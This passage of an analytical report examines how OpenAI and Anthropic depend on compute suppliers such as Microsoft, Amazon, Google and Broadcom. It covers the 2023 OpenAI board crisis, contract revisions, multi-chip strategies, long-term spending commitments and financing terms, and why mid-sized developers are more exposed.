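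The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees, which made their threat to leave much easier to believe. A start-up would have needed time to raise money and find chips. Microsoft already ran the data centres that OpenAI used and had a licence to its models, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of its work quickly. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher during the crisis that Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

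Microsoft could also have put pressure on OpenAI directly. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment came as computing credits. Forbes reported that some investors hoped Microsoft would withhold those credits to force the board to give in. There is no public evidence that Microsoft did this or threatened to, but the directors must have known how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres.

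Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return, whereas Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, recalled that he wanted "to restore things to as they had been", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Nadella acknowledged helping Altman return, which he could have done without making a formal demand.

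The staff's threat to leave was probably the stronger pressure. Investors had pushed for Altman's return all weekend, and the board still refused on Sunday. It gave way only after nearly the whole company had threatened to resign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had voted to dismiss Altman, but he changed his mind because he feared OpenAI would collapse, and then signed the employees' letter.

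The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and the crisis endangered a planned employee share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some would probably have left even without Microsoft's offer, since rivals were also recruiting. But the offer let employees threaten to leave together for a company with enough chips for their work. Nadella's announcement and the letter came within hours of each other, so nobody can measure how much each contributed.

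Microsoft thus helped change a developer's leadership without withholding anything. It made refusing harder for the board by giving the employees somewhere to go. It gained little formal power afterwards. It got a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's new board, which it gave up in July 2024. Parameter reports that messages shown at the trial also reveal that Nadella endorsed one of Altman's suggestions for the board, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined it in 2024.

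### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's exclusivity

OpenAI soon wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build. The two companies revised their contract at least three times from January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | Where it could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft only | Its own services and Microsoft's cloud |
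| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply it first | Largely unchanged |
| October 2025 | Any provider | Some products on any cloud; access for other companies' software mostly on Microsoft's |
| April 2026 | Any provider | Any cloud, but usually Microsoft's first |

OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a public purpose as well as profit. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave that support and dropped its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first (Microsoft, 2025). In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products to 2032. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in the company, then worth about $135 billion, and became free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that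 can do most intellectual work as well as people) without OpenAI.

OpenAI soon benefited from its freedom to choose suppliers. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over this deal but did not sue. Two months later Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Amazon's offer probably made it harder for Microsoft to insist on its remaining exclusive rights.

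Under the April 2026 terms, the latest the companies have announced, Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's new products still appear first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft is still OpenAI's main cloud provider and a large shareholder, but it has become a more direct rival. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft had developed advanced models of its own.

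OpenAI still relied heavily on Microsoft in 2025, although its contract already left it free to look for other suppliers. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, leaked accounts show that about 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its services that year went to Microsoft. Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. New data centres take time to build, so a right to change suppliers may give a developer little protection for the first year or two.

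### Anthropic's pool of four chip families

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors it manages these chips "as a single, fungible pool", using software that sends each piece of work to the chips where it is most productive. If one provider has a fault or raises its prices, Anthropic can send more of its customers' requests to the others. Moving a training job is harder because of the switching costs already described.

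Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Business Insider that a customer able to use four platforms "negotiates very differently than one that can't". Anthropic said the system took years and a lot of money to build. But Werner calls Anthropic's position "managed dependence" and doubts that the system makes the company independent, because models tuned to particular chips are still hard to move.

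The four families also have unequal shares of Anthropic's plans. TPUs account for about 52% of the $782 billion to $807 billion in deals named in its October 2026 prospectus, Nvidia's chips for 32%, Amazon's cloud for 14% and AMD's chips for under 3%. Adding the squares of these shares, as in Hirschman's index, gives about 0.39, a concentration equivalent to that of a market with two to three equal-sized suppliers.

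New suppliers have tended to become shareholders as well. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Anthropic therefore reduced its dependence on Amazon and Google partly with money from Microsoft and Nvidia.

Anthropic's cash also protects it. According to thezvi, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its November share sale raised another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About a quarter of that came from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

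Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion under its computing and other long-term contracts in the year to September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If the payments after the first year are spread evenly, they come to about $116 billion a year. Its September reserves and the November share sale total about $239 billion, enough to cover these contracts for about two and a half years if it had no revenue and no other costs. A lender would therefore struggle to force a quick concession. Cash protects Anthropic less against a chip supplier, because in a shortage there may be no chips to buy.

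### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists the main deals in the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Kind of figure | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion | Rent, without interest | Five years per lease |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | $120.5 billion | Maximum | 2029 |
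| Google | TPUs | $114.5 billion | Minimum | 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | $110 billion | Minimum | 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $44.9 billion | Minimum | 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | $44.6 billion | Maximum | 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | $41.3 billion | Approximate total | 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Over $20 billion | Expected spending | Not stated |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion | Estimate | Deliveries in 2028–31 |

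Press reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments at totals from $417 billion to $895 billion, because the company kept signing deals and journalists counted different things. Business Standard reported that Anthropic's long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* repeats a Fortune calculation that adds the TPU capacity expected from 2028. The total in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* covers six suppliers in a September draft. The Wall Street Journal's $750 billion, repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), includes deals that Anthropic was still negotiating.

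| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements signed by early 2026 |
| $518 billion | Six suppliers, including the most that SpaceX could then receive and AMD's expected sales |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion for later TPUs |
| $750 billion | Over $600 billion signed, plus up to $150 billion under negotiation |
| $782–807 billion | All the deals in the previous table |
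| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, published on 2 November |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the $807 billion as a fixed debt, since it includes possible spending as well as commitments. Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion is the best measure of what it has signed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that this figure leaves out the later TPUs and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed price. Adding them would bring the total to between $1.04 trillion and $1.07 trillion.

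The deals in the table with fixed or maximum prices add up to about $637 billion. Google's commitment rose by about $6.5 billion in the November filing, which leaves roughly $250 billion from other agreements. Long data centre leases probably account for much of this remainder, because Anthropic's total includes payments up to 2045, nine years after the last of the named cloud contracts ends.

### If a quarter of the capacity disappeared

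If Anthropic lost a supplier that provided a quarter of its compute, the effect under the cost formula explained earlier would depend on σ, which measures how easily the lost compute can be replaced. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $22.4 billion.

| Ease of replacement | Rise in cost of compute | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 6) | 6% | $1.3 billion |
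| Moderate (σ = 3) | 15% | $3.5 billion |
| Hard (σ = 1.78) | 45% | $10 billion |

A company with more than $100 billion in cash could afford any of these. But the formula assumes that the other suppliers have spare capacity. With σ = 3, Anthropic would have to buy 54% more from them to do the same amount of work. If they could provide nothing extra, Anthropic would keep the equivalent of only 65% of its computing power.

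Anthropic's experience in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that some spare capacity is available at a higher price. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could serve, so it took on another $5 billion of compute under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. It would need far more compute than that if a supplier suddenly cut it off.

The formula also leaves out lost sales of Claude through the supplier's cloud, which could cost more than the compute, and the damage to a training job that stops halfway. It treats suppliers as independent, although a problem at a shared chip factory would affect all of them.

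### What suppliers would lose

*'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX has the right to end Anthropic's lease, but doing so would be expensive because it would lose Anthropic's rent.

Microsoft's order book shows a similar dependence. Foley reports that at the end of 2025 customers had contracted to buy $625 billion of its cloud services, and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of the total, about $281 billion. If the total included Anthropic's $30 billion, the two developers together accounted for about half. Some investors worried because OpenAI was not yet profitable. Microsoft will earn the money only if OpenAI stays in business and can pay, so it has a strong reason to keep serving OpenAI.

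Anthropic's minimum payments are about $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, amounts too large for either company to give up lightly. Amazon has also built a data-centre campus, Rainier, specifically to train and run Anthropic's models. If Anthropic left, Amazon would have to find other customers willing to adapt their software to its chips.

Suppliers have more to lose by harming a developer if they own shares in it. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the price of its November share sale. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports that Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by July 2026, which gave it about 5% of the company. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* reports that Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft all took part in OpenAI's $122 billion fundraising in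 March. A supplier that owns shares in both developers may care less which of them wins, but it would lose money by ruining either.

Anthropic has limited the control that comes with these shares. Amazon can own at most 12% of the company and has no votes, board seat or observer at board meetings, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon therefore can't use its shares to direct Anthropic, but it can still influence the company in other ways, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2023 without a vote on its board.

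### Paying for capacity that may not arrive

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, four of the six suppliers in Anthropic's September draft, accounted for about 80% of the $518 billion. Anthropic must pay them nearly all of that amount whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, if it bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes an investor who calls the infrastructure companies the biggest guaranteed winners, but notes that they take the risk of building or buying the capacity first.

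These contracts also give suppliers a reason to meet their obligations. If Amazon seriously breached its contract and failed to fix the breach, Anthropic could cancel, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion. Anthropic would no longer have to pay, but it would still have to find other chips, possibly during a shortage.

Promising to spend a set sum does not guarantee a set amount of computing power. If Amazon raised its prices by 20%, $110 billion would buy about 17% less. Anthropic may have negotiated fixed prices, but it warns investors in its prospectus that suppliers' compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA.

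Some of the capacity may never become available. Either Lambda or Anthropic can cancel $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion deal if Lambda does not secure a lease on the data centre in time. Nscale, another specialised cloud provider, can charge Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. This protects Anthropic from paying for missing chips but would not replace them. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that, according to the November filing, partners might also fail to borrow enough to buy the chips they had promised. Anthropic could therefore lose capacity because a lender turned down one of its suppliers, even if nobody intended to put pressure on Anthropic.

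### Building their own chips and data centres

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would develop its own AI chips with Broadcom, and it planned to start using them in late 2026. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI also intends to buy chips from Google. If its own design works well, OpenAI will no longer have to wait for Nvidia or another designer to allocate chips for the work that runs on its own.

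But OpenAI will still need another company to manufacture its chips. TSMC makes the leading processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so even Anthropic, which uses four chip families, depends largely on one company's factories. These processors also need high-bandwidth memory from the same three producers. A developer that designs its own chips has to compete for manufacturing capacity and memory with Nvidia, which has reserved supplies years in advance. Broadcom is also becoming important to both developers, because it helps design OpenAI's chips and the Google TPUs that Anthropic uses.

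Anthropic has concentrated on data centres. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build them with Fluidstack, a British company, in Texas, New York and other places. Banker's *Anthropic ще инвестира 50 млрд. долара в нови AI центрове в САЩ* (2025) describes this as its first large infrastructure project without Amazon or Google. Under its wider plan, Anthropic Direct, outside companies provide the land, power and daily operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. These companies could still fail to deliver or ask for more money, but most have no AI model of their own to favour.

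Leasing chips directly makes Anthropic more dependent on whoever finances them. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its lease payments. Google may provide up to $20 billion and Amazon up to $15 billion, so suppliers could finance up to $77 billion in total.

If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the interest rate on Broadcom's loans rises from 9% to 13%, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also exchange the debt for shares at 85% of their market price, so $10 billion of debt would become almost $11.8 billion of shares. Anthropic would face these terms just when it was short of money, and Broadcom could then bargain over whether to relax them.

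Anthropic told investors that raising money from the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and lenders. Its November share sale raised more than the $77 billion that the three suppliers might provide. It is less certain whether Anthropic can borrow against TPUs without Broadcom's guarantee. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA said TPUs would be harder to lease to another customer than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use TPUs.

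### Why smaller developers cannot do the same

Moorhead thinks only the biggest AI companies can afford to move work between several kinds of chip. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, also doubts the investment is worthwhile for smaller developers, which have fewer chips to spread the engineering cost over.

OpenAI and Anthropic also owe their other protections to their size. Suppliers invested in them because they expected enormous orders, and Amazon accepted non-voting shares to benefit from their growth. A start-up that spends $50 million a year on compute can't offer a cloud provider anything comparable. It would make up less than 0.01% of an order book like Microsoft's, so losing it would barely affect Microsoft. The start-up would also struggle to borrow against unfamiliar chips or hold two years of payments in reserve.

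A very small developer may not need these methods, because it can easily move to another provider. Mid-sized developers are probably the most exposed. Poolside, for example, planned to use more than 40,000 Nvidia GPUs, which is too many to replace at short notice but not enough to make Nvidia worry about losing the customer.
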